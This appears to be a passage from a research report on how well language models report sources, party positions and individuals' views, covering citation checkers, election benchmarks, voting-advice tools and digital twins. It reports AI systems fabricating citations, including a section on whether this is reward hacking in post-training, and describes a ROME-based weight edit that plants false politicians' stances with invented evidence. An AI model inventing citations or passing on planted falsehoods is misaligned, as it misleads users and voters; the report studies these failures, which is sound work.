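| GPT-5.1 | 83.7% | 41.1% | 4% |
| GPT-5.1 with database lookups | 96.7% | 47.8% | 4% |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | 91.1% | 70.2% | 3% |
| Rule-based program, then Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 99.0% | 3.7% | 35% |

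False references are rare, so most flags are false alarms even with the best of these checkers. The problem would be worse at the rate Xu and colleagues found in published papers. At that rate, about ten of 30,000 references would be false, and Claude Sonnet 4.6 would flag nine of them along with more than 4,800 real ones. Each false alarm casts suspicion on a named author, so a person has to check every flag.

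Database lookups helped GPT-5.1 catch more false references but also increased its false alarms, because it tended to flag a reference as soon as one database had no match. No database is complete, so Kim and colleagues recommend flagging a reference only if it is missing from all of them or its details conflict with a record. The checker in the last row uses a rule-based program for the clear cases and passes the uncertain ones to Claude. It would probably score lower on a different test, because the researchers developed the program alongside this one.

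The researchers made most of the false references in the test by altering real ones, and false references from actual papers may be harder to judge. When Xu and colleagues showed their 13 models 100 references from published papers, half of them invalid, the models classified 38% correctly on average, which is worse than guessing. Which checker is best also depends on how a false reference is defined, since some people would count a real paper cited with the wrong conference name and others would call that a slip.

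These tools check only bibliographic details. They would pass all five of Gozel's failed claims if the references were correctly written, and a similar tool for statutes would pass nearly all the wrong citations of Colombian law. Gozel's own remedy, which addresses whether a source supports a claim, is a program that blocks publication unless every quantitative claim is linked to an exact quote from its source. The clinical results suggest that someone should also read each quote to check that it supports the whole claim.

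### Are fake citations a form of reward hacking?

*Reward hacking* means scoring well on a measure while doing worse at what the measure is supposed to represent. Post-training turns a base model, which has only learned to continue text, into an assistant. In some stages of post-training, people or programs rate the model's answers. If the raters prefer answers with citations but don't look the citations up, a fake citation raises the rating as much as a real one.

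*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (Naboulsi, November 2026) tested this explanation by putting 900 questions on law, science and medicine to 12 versions of open-weight models, from three model families at four stages of training. Some questions were about well-known works, some about obscure ones and some about works that do not exist. Each version answered every question with four different prompts.

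When the prompt asked for at least two citations, the estimated share of the post-trained versions' answers with at least one fabricated citation rose from 34% to 74%. In the base models it fell from 9% to 1%, but those models often did not follow the request, and a fourth base model added later fabricated more when asked. When the prompt asked for a longer answer without mentioning citations, the share in the post-trained versions was about 45%, so length explains only part of the rise.

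The results fit the reward explanation but don't establish it. A model that has learned to follow instructions will also try to produce two citations when asked for two. Naboulsi had predicted that post-training would increase fabrication most for obscure works, where the incentive to invent is strongest, but it didn't. The odds of a fabricated citation were already 10 times the base model's after the first stage of post-training, and 17 times after the later stages. In the first stage the model imitates example answers and receives no reward, so much of the rise must have another cause.

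To test whether careless raters would favour such answers, Naboulsi trained a simple program to compare answers by surface features, such as the number of citations and how plausible the authors' names looked. It chose the post-trained model's answer in 86% of pairs. When both answers had the same number of citations, it chose the two models' answers almost equally often. A rater like this would reward extra citations, real or not, but would not be swayed by convincing details. The experiment doesn't show that the raters in any company's training behaved this way.

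The fabrication rates may be too high, because the checking system was more likely to label a real work fake than to miss a fake one. In a hand-checked sample, 48 of the 60 citations it labeled fabricated actually were. Naboulsi also planned to count real works cited for claims they don't support, but the system recorded none. That error is common elsewhere, so the system probably failed to detect it, and the study's findings apply only to whether sources exist. The study tested no commercial models.

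Naboulsi's own answer is "possibly, but not proven". To settle the question, researchers would need to train copies of one model with different rewards, for example using one grader that looks up every citation and another that only counts them.

The prompt makes a difference whatever the cause. When Naboulsi told the models that admitting uncertainty was better than giving a wrong citation, the share of answers with a citation fell from 68% to 32%. The ten models Naser tested gave no citations in 3,030 answers to prompts that did not request them. Not asking for citations prevents fake ones, but it leaves the reader with no source to check. For a report of someone's position, it is better to ask for a source and explicitly allow the model to answer that it has none.

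## Views of public figures reported from memory

When a model describes a politician's or party's positions from memory, a tester can check the description only if somebody has already compiled a record of those positions. For parties, *voting advice applications* provide one. These questionnaires match voters to parties by comparing the voters' answers with the parties' official ones.

### Testing models on party positions

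Germany's best-known voting advice application is the Wahl-O-Mat, run by the Federal Agency for Civic Education. For the 2025 federal election it had 38 statements, such as "Germany should continue to support Ukraine militarily". Each party answered "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" and could add a short explanation. Researchers test a model by giving it a statement, a party and a year, asking how the party answered, and comparing the reply with the official answer.

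*From Global Benchmarks to Local Evaluations* (Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, 2026) gave this test to 39 models as part of MÖVE, a benchmark for the German public sector. The answers came from the 2013, 2017, 2021 and 2025 federal elections and covered 4,788 positions held by 64 parties.

Of these answers, 47.5% are "agree", 39.7% "disagree" and 12.8% "neutral". A program that always answered "agree" would therefore score 47.5%. The last column of the table shows how much of the gap between that score and 100% each of the ten best models closed, calculated as (accuracy − 47.5) / (100 − 47.5).

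| Model | Accuracy | Progress from "always agree" to perfect |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | 67.1% | 37% |
| GPT-4o Mini | 67.1% | 37% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 66.7% | 37% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 66.3% | 36% |
| Mistral Small 3.1 | 64.5% | 32% |
| GPT-4o | 62.4% | 28% |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 61.9% | 27% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 61.0% | 26% |
| SauerkrautLM Mixtral 8x7B | 60.7% | 25% |
| DeepSeek R1 32B | 60.1% | 24% |

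The top four are effectively tied, since chance could move each score by more than a point. Larger models generally did better, although GPT-4o Mini beat the larger GPT-4o. European models had no advantage on German politics. *MÖVE* (2026), the longer paper on the benchmark by Dalerci, Michael and colleagues, reports that the small European models had a median accuracy of 31.2%, about what random guessing among three answers would produce.

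Current models may do considerably better. GPT-4o Mini came out in July 2024 and DeepSeek R1 in January 2025, before the Wahl-O-Mat published the parties' answers for the 2025 election in February. Both models therefore had to infer those answers from what they had learned about the parties earlier. Accuracy is probably also higher for the few parties that most voters ask about, since most of the 64 are obscure.

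The test also gives no credit for *abstention*, a reply such as "I don't know" or "I can't confirm their position." "Neutral" counts as a position, so a model that chooses it for lack of information is usually wrong. Dalerci and colleagues also removed every statement on which a party had given no answer, so "the party has no official position" was never the correct reply.

These scores don't measure a model's own political leanings, since a model could favour one party's answers when answering for itself and still report every party's positions accurately. Researchers measure those leanings by asking the model to answer the statements for itself. The University of Copenhagen's *Researchers* (2026) describes a study that did this in early 2026 with statements from Danish voting tests.

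### AI voting tools in the 2025 German election

*A Cautionary Tale About "Neutrally" Informative AI Tools* (Dormuth, Franke and colleagues, 2025) reports that two AI websites, Wahl.Chat and WAHLWEISE, deviated from parties' official positions in 25% to 54% of cases. Research on this subject sometimes cites these figures, but they don't measure memory, because both sites retrieved passages from party manifestos before answering. The researchers asked about five parties' positions on the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements, using two phrasings, for 380 questions per site.

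Wahl.Chat's answers differed from the official ones 25% of the time, but only 21 answers (5.53%) gave the opposite position. In the other mismatches, either the party or Wahl.Chat was neutral. One reversal concerned a statement that new heating systems should still be allowed to run entirely on fossil fuels. The liberal FDP had agreed. Wahl.Chat inferred that the party might be opposed because it promotes climate-friendly technology, although a party can promote such technology without wanting to ban fossil-fuel heating.

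The 54% figure for WAHLWEISE is harder to interpret because Dormuth and colleagues counted a response as "neutral" when the model refused to answer or said that context was missing. Many of the mismatches may therefore have been failures to answer, which are less harmful than false attributions.

WAHLWEISE's answers also depended heavily on how the question was phrased. One version offered "neutral" as an option, and the other asked only whether the party agreed or not. With the second version, WAHLWEISE switched from "agree" or "neutral" to "disagree" for 99 of the 190 combinations of party and statement, and never in the other direction. For example, one answer was that the Social Democrats did not agree with continued military support for Ukraine, and the reason given was that their programme took no clear position. The programme explicitly supported it, but WAHLWEISE had missed the passage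 and treated the apparent lack of a position as disagreement.

Some results changed when the researchers repeated a few questions several days later, particularly for Wahl.Chat. The figures describe two tools in February 2025, so they don't give a general error rate for AI.

### Why the right stance is not enough

Peters, Hollbeck and colleagues (2026), in *Polistemics*, argue that stance accuracy is a poor proxy for how well a model informs voters. A model can give a party's stance correctly and still invent the reasons for it, praise or criticise it, or sound certain when the evidence is unclear. A stance label also omits conditions. For example, Tom Adeyemi, the fictional shopkeeper, would accept a charge on cars only if the bus service improved first.

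The researchers scored three qualities: faithfulness to the evidence, impartiality, and *epistemic calibration*, or expressing only as much certainty as the evidence allows. In May and June 2026 they tested GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.6 Flash on the positions of seven German and eight Dutch parties in the 2025 national elections. They gave the models a standardised version of each party's own explanation from the voting advice application, then altered that evidence in five ways. Three smaller models judged the answers using a series of yes-or-no questions, with the majority deciding.

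The table gives the average scores across the three models for Germany.

| Condition | Evidence supplied | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | The party's explanation | 97% |
| Noisy | The explanation among four similar but irrelevant passages | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Counterfactual | A position taken from an ideologically distant party | Within 1 point of baseline |
| Absent | No relevant passage | 86% |
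| Vague | The explanation rewritten to make the stance unclear | 85% |
| Contradictory | The explanation plus a conflicting passage from another party | 80% |

The "absent" condition comes closest to a test of memory. GPT-5.4 abstained every time and scored 100%. Claude scored 83% and Qwen 74%, because they usually acknowledged that the evidence was missing but often answered from memory anyway. Of these answers, 93% of Claude's and 79% of Qwen's matched the party's official stance. These last two percentages aren't comparable with the 67.1% in MÖVE, since they cover prominent parties, a recent election and only the questions the models answered.

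A stance test would reward Claude for those answers, but *Polistemics* penalises them. The penalty is debatable because the prompt did not tell the models to rely only on the documents. Clearly labelled recollections that are right 93% of the time could also be useful to a voter, although the voter cannot tell which 7% are wrong.

When the evidence was vague, the models pointed this out in only 61% of cases, and in 24% they added claims that the evidence did not support. When passages conflicted in the German test, GPT-5.4 and Qwen often adopted the first one, which tended to be the party's real position. Peters and colleagues suspect that the models' prior knowledge of the parties influenced the choice. For the BSW, a German party founded in 2024, the models more often merged the two passages into one position, perhaps because they had too little prior knowledge of the party to detect the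 conflict. These explanations fit the results, but the study did not measure prior knowledge directly.

Models also tended to tone down the parties' language, most noticeably for the far-right AfD. Replacing party names with labels such as "Party A" reduced the softening for the AfD, so the name seems to have mattered. But the judges agreed less about softened language than about the other signs of partiality. The researchers had also made the parties' explanations longer and more intense when standardising them, so some of the apparent softening may have brought the text closer to what the parties originally wrote.

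For Germany, Claude scored 91.8% across all conditions, GPT-5.4 91.3% and Qwen 86.6%. The models ranked in the same order for the Netherlands, with somewhat higher scores. Nobody checked the judges' verdicts against human ratings, and the scoring gives an unsupported detail the same weight as an invented central argument. These overall figures are therefore less informative than the results for each condition.

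### From positions to voting advice

Someone who asks a model how to vote relies on its account of the parties' positions, which they may not see. Atkinson and Saproza (2026), in *Hi Gemini, Who Should I Vote For?*, tested this with Gemini 3 Flash, a model that Google has since replaced. They used a survey of 6,022 people who had voted in the 2025 German election. They gave Gemini each person's views on taxes, immigration and climate policy, on scales from 1 to 11, and how important each issue was to that person, from 1 to 5. Gemini had to recommend a party without being given the parties' positions.

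For comparison, the researchers calculated each voter's best match from political scientists' ratings of the parties. A party's match, or *congruence*, is:

congruence = −Σ wᵢ × |xᵢ − zᵢ|

Here xᵢ is the voter's position on issue *i*, zᵢ is the party's, and wᵢ is the issue's importance to the voter. A score of 0 means perfect agreement, and larger disagreements make the score more negative.

Suppose a voter is at 4 on taxes, 8 on immigration and 6 on climate, with importance ratings of 2, 5 and 3. Party A is at 5, 7 and 7, so its score is −(2 + 5 + 3) = −10. Party B is at 4, 10 and 8, so its score is −(0 + 10 + 6) = −16, and A is the better match. If a model mistakenly places A at 5 on immigration, the issue the voter rates most important, that one error lowers A's score to −20 and the model recommends B instead.

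Gemini chose the best-matching party for just under 70% of voters. In just over half of cases, the party it recommended matched the voter's views better than the party they had voted for, and in about 12% it matched them worse. The gains were largest for people with little interest in politics or little formal education. Three issues are only a small part of what people vote on, so a better match on them doesn't mean that the person voted wrongly.

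The errors favoured some parties over others. Gemini recommended the AfD to 29% of voters, compared with 19% under the expert ratings, and the left-wing party Die Linke to 2%, compared with 5%. Most of the extra AfD recommendations went to people whose best match was another party on the right. Atkinson and Saproza suggest that Gemini may have rated the conservative CDU/CSU as more moderate on immigration than the experts did, which would produce the same kind of mistake as in the example. It may also have weighed the issues differently. Asking Gemini to place every party on the three scales before it gave advice would help separate these explanations.

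### Recording and rewriting a politician's views

Individual politicians' positions are harder to compile, because many never fill in a questionnaire. The US website OnTheIssues uses speeches, votes and policy decisions to summarise whether a politician supports or opposes various proposals. In *Can Factual Opinions Be Edited (Manipulated) in Large Language Models?*, Cao, Yin and colleagues (2026) used the site to build a dataset of 2,178 stances held by 261 public figures across 19 issue categories. Each entry records a person, an issue and a stance, for example that Donald Trump opposes "Higher taxes on the wealthy".

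Cao and colleagues' dataset can't show how accurately models recall politicians' views. The researchers wanted to test whether they could change what a model recalls, so they removed the stances that their two test models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B (both small models from 2024), could not reproduce. They also removed entries marked "neutral" or "no opinion".

Two-way labels also lose detail. Someone who opposes an "Absolute right to gun ownership" might want a near-total ban or only background checks. A test of recall would also need a suitable baseline, as the Wahl-O-Mat test does with "always agree". American politicians often vote with their party, so a program that assigned each politician the party's position might score well without any information about the individual. The most informative cases are those where a politician departs from the party's position.

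Cao and colleagues changed a model's account of a person's views by reversing one stance at a time. One method, ROME, finds the layer of the model that appears to store a fact and changes the parameters there. GPT-4.1 then scored the edited model's answers 0 if the model did not adopt the false stance, 1 if it stated the stance without good supporting evidence, and 2 if it also gave evidence consistent with the stance.

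Plain edits were superficial. An edited version of Mistral, for example, stated that Kamala Harris supported an absolute right to gun ownership, then described her efforts to ban assault weapons. The researchers therefore asked the edited model for evidence of the false stance and edited it a second time to include that evidence. The results for Llama 3.1 were:

| Version | False stance: direct question | False stance: after the user objects | True stances: same person, other issues | True stances: other people, same issue |
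|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 0.04 | 0.02 | 1.73 | 1.74 |
| Edited with ROME | 0.99 | 0.91 | 0.08 | 0.75 |
| Edited again with invented evidence | 1.64 | 1.21 | 0.29 | 1.46 |

Higher numbers in the first two score columns mean that the false account was more convincing, and higher numbers in the last two mean that the model kept more of its accurate knowledge. The second edit made the false stance much more persuasive. One version of Llama claimed that Harris opposed higher taxes on the wealthy and cited statements from her "2016 presidential campaign", though she did not run for president that year.

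The edits hardly affected scores on general reasoning tests, so an ordinary benchmark would not reveal the tampering. Questions about the same politician's other views probably would reveal it, because the edited model no longer answered most of them accurately. The method requires access to a model's parameters, so the main risk is that someone distributes an altered copy of an open-weight model. The experiment doesn't show that a user could change a commercial assistant's account of a politician by talking to it.

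### Outdated positions and little-known candidates

A model's memory can be wrong even if no one has tampered with it, because politicians change their positions after its training data ends. The MÖVE prompt specifies an election year, but people asking everyday questions usually mean the present. A model trained only on articles from 2024 would still report that Maria Lindqvist supports a charge on cars, although she has since changed her position. A good test would include people known to have changed their minds and ask about their views with and without a date.

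Web search reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. In June 2026, De la Fuente, Read and Benzoni (2026, *Chatbots and the Ballot Box*) asked six models about American voting rules with search turned on. In English, 6% of all answers were outdated, including 20% of DeepSeek V4 Pro's. The questions were about procedures such as registration, but a search can return an old interview just as easily as an old page about a deadline.

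There may be few texts about little-known candidates for a model to learn from or find. Yamil Velez, a political scientist at Columbia University, argues in The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Who should I vote for?* (2026) that current tools probably favour candidates who are more vocal in the local press and on social media. In response, some campaigns now publish more material in formats that chatbots seem more likely to use, such as bullet points.

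*AI Voting Advice in Japan's 2026 General Election* (Miyazaki and Hall, 2026) supports this concern at the level of parties. Miyazaki and Hall gave 36,300 invented voter profiles to five models with web search. All five tended to recommend the Communist Party to voters with left-wing views, although other parties held similar positions. The researchers attribute this to the party's website and newspaper, which the models could read freely. For a candidate with almost no public record, a model may predict the candidate's views from what members of the same party usually think, rather than report them.

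### What the 2026 election audits checked

Several organisations audited chatbots before the American midterm elections in November 2026, but most tested answers about voting procedures or who was standing. None appears to have published an error rate for answers about named candidates' positions.

*We asked AI chatbots to make voter guides* (Schaul and Duncan, 2026), a Washington Post audit, covered more than 3,000 guides written by six chatbots. Google's AI Mode placed a Maryland address in the wrong district and listed Representative Steny Hoyer as a candidate there, though he had announced his retirement in January. For a Wyoming address, Claude listed as Senate candidates two people who were running for state treasurer and superintendent of schools. A voter who asked for the Senate candidates' views on foreign policy could have received an accurate account of the views of people who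 weren't running for Senate.

A study by the company Forum AI put more than 3,100 questions about the news to ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok. Nearly 36% of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error, according to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026). That figure includes every kind of factual error, so it doesn't measure how often the chatbots misreported someone's views. *The Chatbots Reply to Their Critics* adds that the chatbots wrongly attributed quotations to public figures "hundreds of times". In one case, Claude credited remarks about campaigning to Representative Raúl Grijalva, who had died months earlier.

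Two other investigations did look at policy positions. One compared chatbots' accounts of the Georgia Senate candidates Jon Ossoff and Mike Collins. NOTUS's *Democrats Are Getting Some Answers to Their Chatbot Problems* reports that the answers about candidates' platforms reflected the quality of the information about them online. In the other, conducted before the 2026 Welsh election, Meta AI misrepresented the Liberal Democrats' income tax plans and often left out important policies, according to *AI chatbots giving misleading voting advice in run-up to election*. These examples show that such errors occur but not how common they are.

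A better audit would list candidates' documented positions, with a source and date for each, before questioning the chatbots. It would include local candidates as well as famous ones, and count wrong answers separately from abstentions. Otherwise, a chatbot that declined to answer about obscure candidates could look less accurate than one that guessed.

### Questions that presuppose a view

Users sometimes ask questions that wrongly assume a person holds a position. For example, a user might ask, "Why does Lindqvist want to charge drivers across the whole city?" when she never took that position. To give a helpful-sounding answer, a model would have to invent reasons for it.

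WAHLWEISE made a mistake of this kind in 2025, when Dormuth and colleagues asked it which party most likely represented the values of the "Free National Socialists", a neo-Nazi group whose name they had slightly misspelt. The question implied that some party in the system did. WAHLWEISE chose the FDP, explaining that the party's liberal outlook is often associated with free thinking. When they asked again with different capitalisation and a longer chat history, it answered that no party represented those values.

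Newer models handle false premises about elections fairly well. De la Fuente and colleagues also gave their six models leading questions based on false or misleading claims about topics such as voting machines and non-citizens voting. No model affirmed the claims more than 4% of the time in English, though Meta's Muse Spark gave ambiguous or hedging answers to 22% of them and Gemini 3.5 Flash to 18%. But fact-checkers had already covered these well-known controversies. A false premise about a local councillor's views is less likely to have been refuted anywhere, so the model would have to detect the lack of evidence by itself.

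A false premise can also come from a search result. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026), a study of AI agents, collected articles that chatbots had cited or might find when asked for recent news about Abdul El-Sayed, a Senate candidate in Michigan. One article attributed to him views about the 9/11 attacks that he did not hold. An assistant that trusted that article could misreport his views even if the user's question was neutral.

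Testing whether a model reports a politician's position or goes along with the user requires several versions of the same question. For a politician who supports a wealth tax, a tester could ask the model what she thinks of it, why she supports it and why she opposes it, then compare the answers. The tester should also ask for her view on a subject she has never publicly discussed. MÖVE and the OnTheIssues dataset both exclude such cases, so a model could score perfectly on either and still invent a position whenever a politician has none on record.

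## Predicting views a person never stated

If the record doesn't contain someone's position, a model that describes it is making a prediction. Some researchers and companies seek such predictions deliberately by building a *digital twin*, a model set up to answer as a particular person would, and asking it questions that person has never been asked. Most hope to save money on surveying real people, and some want twins that can negotiate or work on a person's behalf.

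### Building and testing a twin

Most digital twins are ordinary language models given a long prompt that contains information about the person and an instruction to answer as they would. The information may be a few demographic facts (age, education, party), answers to earlier surveys, an interview transcript or the person's own writings. Developers can also *fine-tune* a model, which means changing its parameters by training it further on such material.

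To test a twin, researchers ask people a long list of questions and hold back some of the answers. They then give the model the other material and compare its predictions with the hidden answers. They also have to remove questions that the material already answers. If the material includes "I never go to church", for example, a question about church attendance doesn't test prediction. Since people don't always answer the same way twice, researchers often repeat the questions a few weeks later to see how consistent each person is.

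### How much of a score is individual

Suppose a woman repeats 80% of her answers when asked again, and her digital twin matches 66% of her original ones. Researchers often divide the second figure by the first, which gives 0.83, and describe the twin as 83% as accurate as the woman herself. But a program that uses no information about her, and always picks the most common answer in the sample, might match 60%, for a score of 0.75. In that case, using information about her has added 6 percentage points, out of the 20 between the program's accuracy and her own consistency.

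Dividing by consistency is reasonable, because a person's inconsistency shouldn't count against their twin. But a twin can match a person's answers more often than those answers match each other. If someone answers "yes" to a question 90% of the time and "no" otherwise, two of their answers will agree 82% of the time (0.9² + 0.1²). A twin that always answers "yes" would match 90% of the time, for a score of 1.10. A score close to 1 therefore doesn't mean that the twin is close to a perfect copy.

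Correlation across people measures whether the twins of people who gave higher answers also give higher answers, not how close each twin's answer is to its person's. *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors* (Peng, Gui and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two demographically similar people who rate their lack of control over their lives at 2 and 4 out of 7. Twins given only the people's demographics might both answer 3, while twins given more information might answer 3 and 5. Each twin is one point off, but only the second pair shows which person feels less in control. The second pair would help someone decide whom to contact, but it would still misstate both people's answers.

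Some studies instead correlate one person's answers with the twin's across many questions. This correlation is usually higher because nearly everyone agrees with some statements, and the twin's score rises if it predicts which ones.

### A thousand interviews

The best-known test began in 2024, when 1,052 American adults each spent about two hours telling an AI interviewer about their lives and their views on society. They then answered the General Social Survey, a long-running American questionnaire, took a personality test, and played economic games for real money. Two weeks later they repeated everything except the interview.

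The first version of the study, which used GPT-4o, became known for its 85% score. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) points out that this was the twins' score divided by people's own consistency, and that twins given only demographics scored about 70%. The score also measured only questionnaire answers, so it did not show that a twin could pass for the person in conversation.

Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) revised their study in November 2026 using Claude Opus 5.5. The table gives the new survey results, in *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion*. The last two columns are calculated from their figures. The final column shows how much of the gap between always guessing the most common answer and matching the person's own consistency each method closes.

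| Basis of the prediction | Answers matched | Divided by 79.5% | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most common answer in the sample | 59.3% | 0.75 | 0% |
| Short self-description | 59.7% | 0.75 | 2% |
| Demographics | 60.4% | 0.76 | 5% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 | 50% |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 | 67% |
| The same person two weeks later | 79.5% | 1.00 | 100% |

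Demographics were almost useless for telling individuals apart, despite a respectable-sounding score of 0.76. The interview helped substantially, and most of that improvement remained when the researchers randomly deleted 80% of the transcript, which lowered accuracy only to 67.1%.

Some of the twins' correct answers were closer to attributions than predictions, because the person had stated the answer in the interview and the twin could have quoted it. Park and colleagues compared all 54,694 pairings of survey and interview questions and removed 27 survey questions that were too similar to an interview question. Even so, people's interviews stated the answer to about one in ten of the remaining survey questions, and gave a basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. If the model got all the stated answers right, and would otherwise have got 60% of them right, they would account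 for about 4 of the 9 points that the interview added over demographics alone.

The interview did not improve predictions in the economic games, in which people decided, for example, how much money to share. On a scale from 0 to 1, twins given the interview and survey answers were off by 0.29 on average. Predicting the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, and when people chose a second time, their choices differed from their first by 0.21. What people say about themselves in an interview may not reveal how they act when money is at stake.

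The personality results show how a correlation across questions can make a twin seem more accurate than it is. The scores predicted by twins given only demographics had a correlation of 0.73 with people's actual scores on five traits, but their average error was no smaller than if they had predicted the sample's average scores for everyone.

Three of the researchers have since founded Simile, a company that sells simulations of people, and a fourth holds shares in it. The team collected the data and did the first analysis before the company existed, but made the revisions afterwards. The interviews are not public, so outsiders can't repeat the most important part of the test.

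### A less flattering test

Peng and colleagues used a public dataset in which more than 2,000 Americans had answered over 500 questions about their personality, reasoning, economic preferences and background. They invited these people back for 19 new studies on subjects from privacy to luxury goods, and 1,784 took part. They then put all of each participant's earlier answers in GPT-4.1's prompt and had the model answer the new questions as that person's twin.

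Accuracy here means how close the twin's answer is to the person's. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the twin is off by one sixth of the range and scores 0.833.

| Information about the person | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
|---|---|---|
| None, with random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| None, with the model's own answers | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| Demographics | 0.746 | 0.15 |
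| Over 500 earlier answers | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The earlier answers improved accuracy by 0.002 over demographics, a difference that could be due to chance. They improved the correlation to 0.20, but this means the twins account for only about 4% of the variation between people on a typical question. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did no better overall.

The two studies reach such different conclusions partly because they measure accuracy differently. Random answers score 35% in Park's study and 63% in Peng's, so Peng's measure leaves less room for improvement. The information given to the twins probably matters more. Park's twins used interviews about people's lives and politics, or their answers to similar survey questions, to predict more answers of that kind. Peng's twins had to predict opinions on hiring algorithms from responses to personality tests and logic puzzles. Park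 and colleagues warn that an interview about fashion would be of little use for predicting someone's exercise habits.

Zhang and Ma (2026), in *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins*, found further evidence that relevance matters. They predicted answers to a personality test nearly as well from the most relevant information about a person as from everything they had. On 17 reasoning and decision tasks from the same public data that Peng and colleagues used, six models were 68% to 72% accurate. But most correlations across people were below 0.30, and on about half the tasks they were no better than chance. Correlations across questions were much higher, as one would expect if the models mostly predict how people in general answer.

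The twins also gave sensible answers more often than people do. In one scenario about whether to vaccinate, roughly 45% of people typically refuse, but in five of the models only 0.2% to 9.4% of the twins did. Peng and colleagues similarly found that twins tended to answer factual questions perfectly when their human counterparts did not. A twin of someone who distrusts vaccines may therefore give an answer that seems reasonable instead of the person's own, just as models sometimes correct a person's false belief when asked to report it.

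People with unusual views or traits are the hardest to predict. Di Cursi, Boldrini and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models as Digital Twins*, gave four older models people's Facebook posts and had the models fill in a 60-question personality test as those people. They then compared the models' answers with those given without any posts. The posts did not consistently help, and neither did adding more of them. The models did best for people who scored near the middle of each trait's scale. For people at the extremes, they often gave middling answers, or did well at one end and badly at the other.

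A low average error can hide poor predictions for people with extreme scores, because most people are near the middle. Di Cursi and colleagues therefore report errors separately for people with low, intermediate and high scores. A test of opinions should do the same, since people with unusual opinions could be harmed most by a digital twin that gives them ordinary ones.

A model can predict a population's views accurately and still get individuals wrong. In *Can AI "digital twins" replace human respondents?*, a report from the survey company Verasight, Morris, Leff and Enns found that digital twins came within 2.1 points of a real poll on approval of Donald Trump, but were off by up to 12.8 points on newer or less prominent questions. Verasight sells surveys of real people, so it has an interest in the answer. But even twins that matched a poll exactly could be wrong about every person. If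 half of a group supports a policy and half opposes it, twins that reversed everyone's position would still show 50% support.

### When the group stands in for the person

Suppose 70% of shopkeepers in a town oppose a charge on cars. A model that predicts opposition for every shopkeeper will get a decent overall score of 70%, but it will be wrong about every shopkeeper who disagrees with the majority. Tom Adeyemi, the fictional shoe seller, would accept a charge if the villages had better buses, but his twin would report the majority view as his.

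A study from Brazil shows how easily a prediction about a group can be mistaken for one about a person. During the 2022 presidential election, 267 volunteers on a website chose between pairs of policies, drawn from 67 proposals by the two main candidates, Lula and Bolsonaro. *Large Language Models and Augmented Democracy*, a doctoral dissertation from October (Gudiño-Rosero, 2026), reports how well fine-tuned models predicted these choices. The researchers trained each model on half of the participants and tested it on the other half. The best, LLaMA-2 7B, predicted 76.7% of choices correctly, compared with 50% by chance. This chapter of the dissertation first appeared as an article in 2024, and all its models are long out of date.

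The models also predicted choices better than a rule that assumes everyone follows their party. When left-wing participants chose between one of Lula's proposals and one that wasn't his, the party rule was right 71% of the time and every model at least 80%. When both proposals came from the same candidate, the party rule couldn't make a prediction, but the models still predicted 65% to 77% of choices correctly.

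The dissertation calls these models personalised digital twins, but they were given only a new participant's demographic details, such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. Two people with the same details would get the same predictions on every pair of proposals, however much they disagreed. The models had also been given other participants' choices, so unlike the party rule, they could learn which proposals were generally popular. Comparing them with a program that always picks the more popular proposal would be a harder test. All six models were more accurate for left-wing participants than for conservatives, and for people with a college education than for those without.

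Giving a twin more information about a person doesn't necessarily stop it from answering like a demographic stereotype. Peng and colleagues measured how far apart sets of answers were on a scale from 0 to 1. Twins given 500 of a person's earlier answers were still closer to twins given only demographics (an average difference of 0.132) than to the real people (0.252).

Park and colleagues had more success. They tested whether twins agreed more with the person or with a prediction based on age, gender, race, ideology and party. Twins based on a short self-description agreed more with the demographic prediction, by 15.6 percentage points. Twins based on the interview and survey answers agreed more with the person, but by only 3.6 points.

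Even these better twins tied people's attitudes too closely to their political ideology. The average correlation between an attitude and ideology was 0.26 among the real participants, 0.57 among twins given only demographics, and 0.38 among twins given the fullest information. Twins of conservatives, for example, gave the full set of conservative answers more often than conservatives do. This makes a twin a poor way to find out where a person disagrees with their own side.

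### The Dennett experiment

Before the American philosopher Daniel Dennett died in 2024, researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, then OpenAI's main model, on 15 of his books and 269 of his articles. He had written so much that there was hardly a shortage of material. The researchers asked Dennett and the model ten philosophical questions, and kept four of the model's answers to each without selecting the best. Readers then saw all five answers to each question and tried to pick out Dennett's.

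*Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher* (2023) reports that 25 experts on Dennett's work picked his own answer over the model's 51% of the time. Chance was 20%, and the researchers had expected 80%. The 302 readers of philosophy blogs did about as well as the experts, while 98 ordinary participants did little better than chance. On two of the ten questions, at least one of the model's answers got more votes from the experts than Dennett's own did.

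One of these questions was whether people could ever build a robot with beliefs. The model answered that some existing robots had beliefs and desires, and 11 of the 25 experts took this for Dennett's answer. Only five chose Dennett's actual answer, that today's smart machines have no beliefs because they can't act on them. The philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel, who worked on the experiment, discusses the result in *DigiDan's “Mistake”* (2025).

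The experts chose wrongly because they knew Dennett's work well. For most of his career he argued that if people can best predict something's behaviour by treating it as having beliefs, then it does have them, and he included chess computers. Late in life he became more sceptical about AI, but he wrote much less about it then. The experts recognised the model's answer because it was the one that best fitted his collected works, but it was the opposite of what Dennett thought when he was asked.

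Passing for someone is therefore different from stating their view correctly. The experts judged which answer was most typical of Dennett, but people don't always give their most typical answer. An imitation can also get the view right and the style wrong. Schwitzgebel thinks the model captured Dennett's ideas better than his wit. The ordinary participants' results are even weaker evidence of accuracy, since people who don't know a philosopher's views can't notice when an answer contradicts them.

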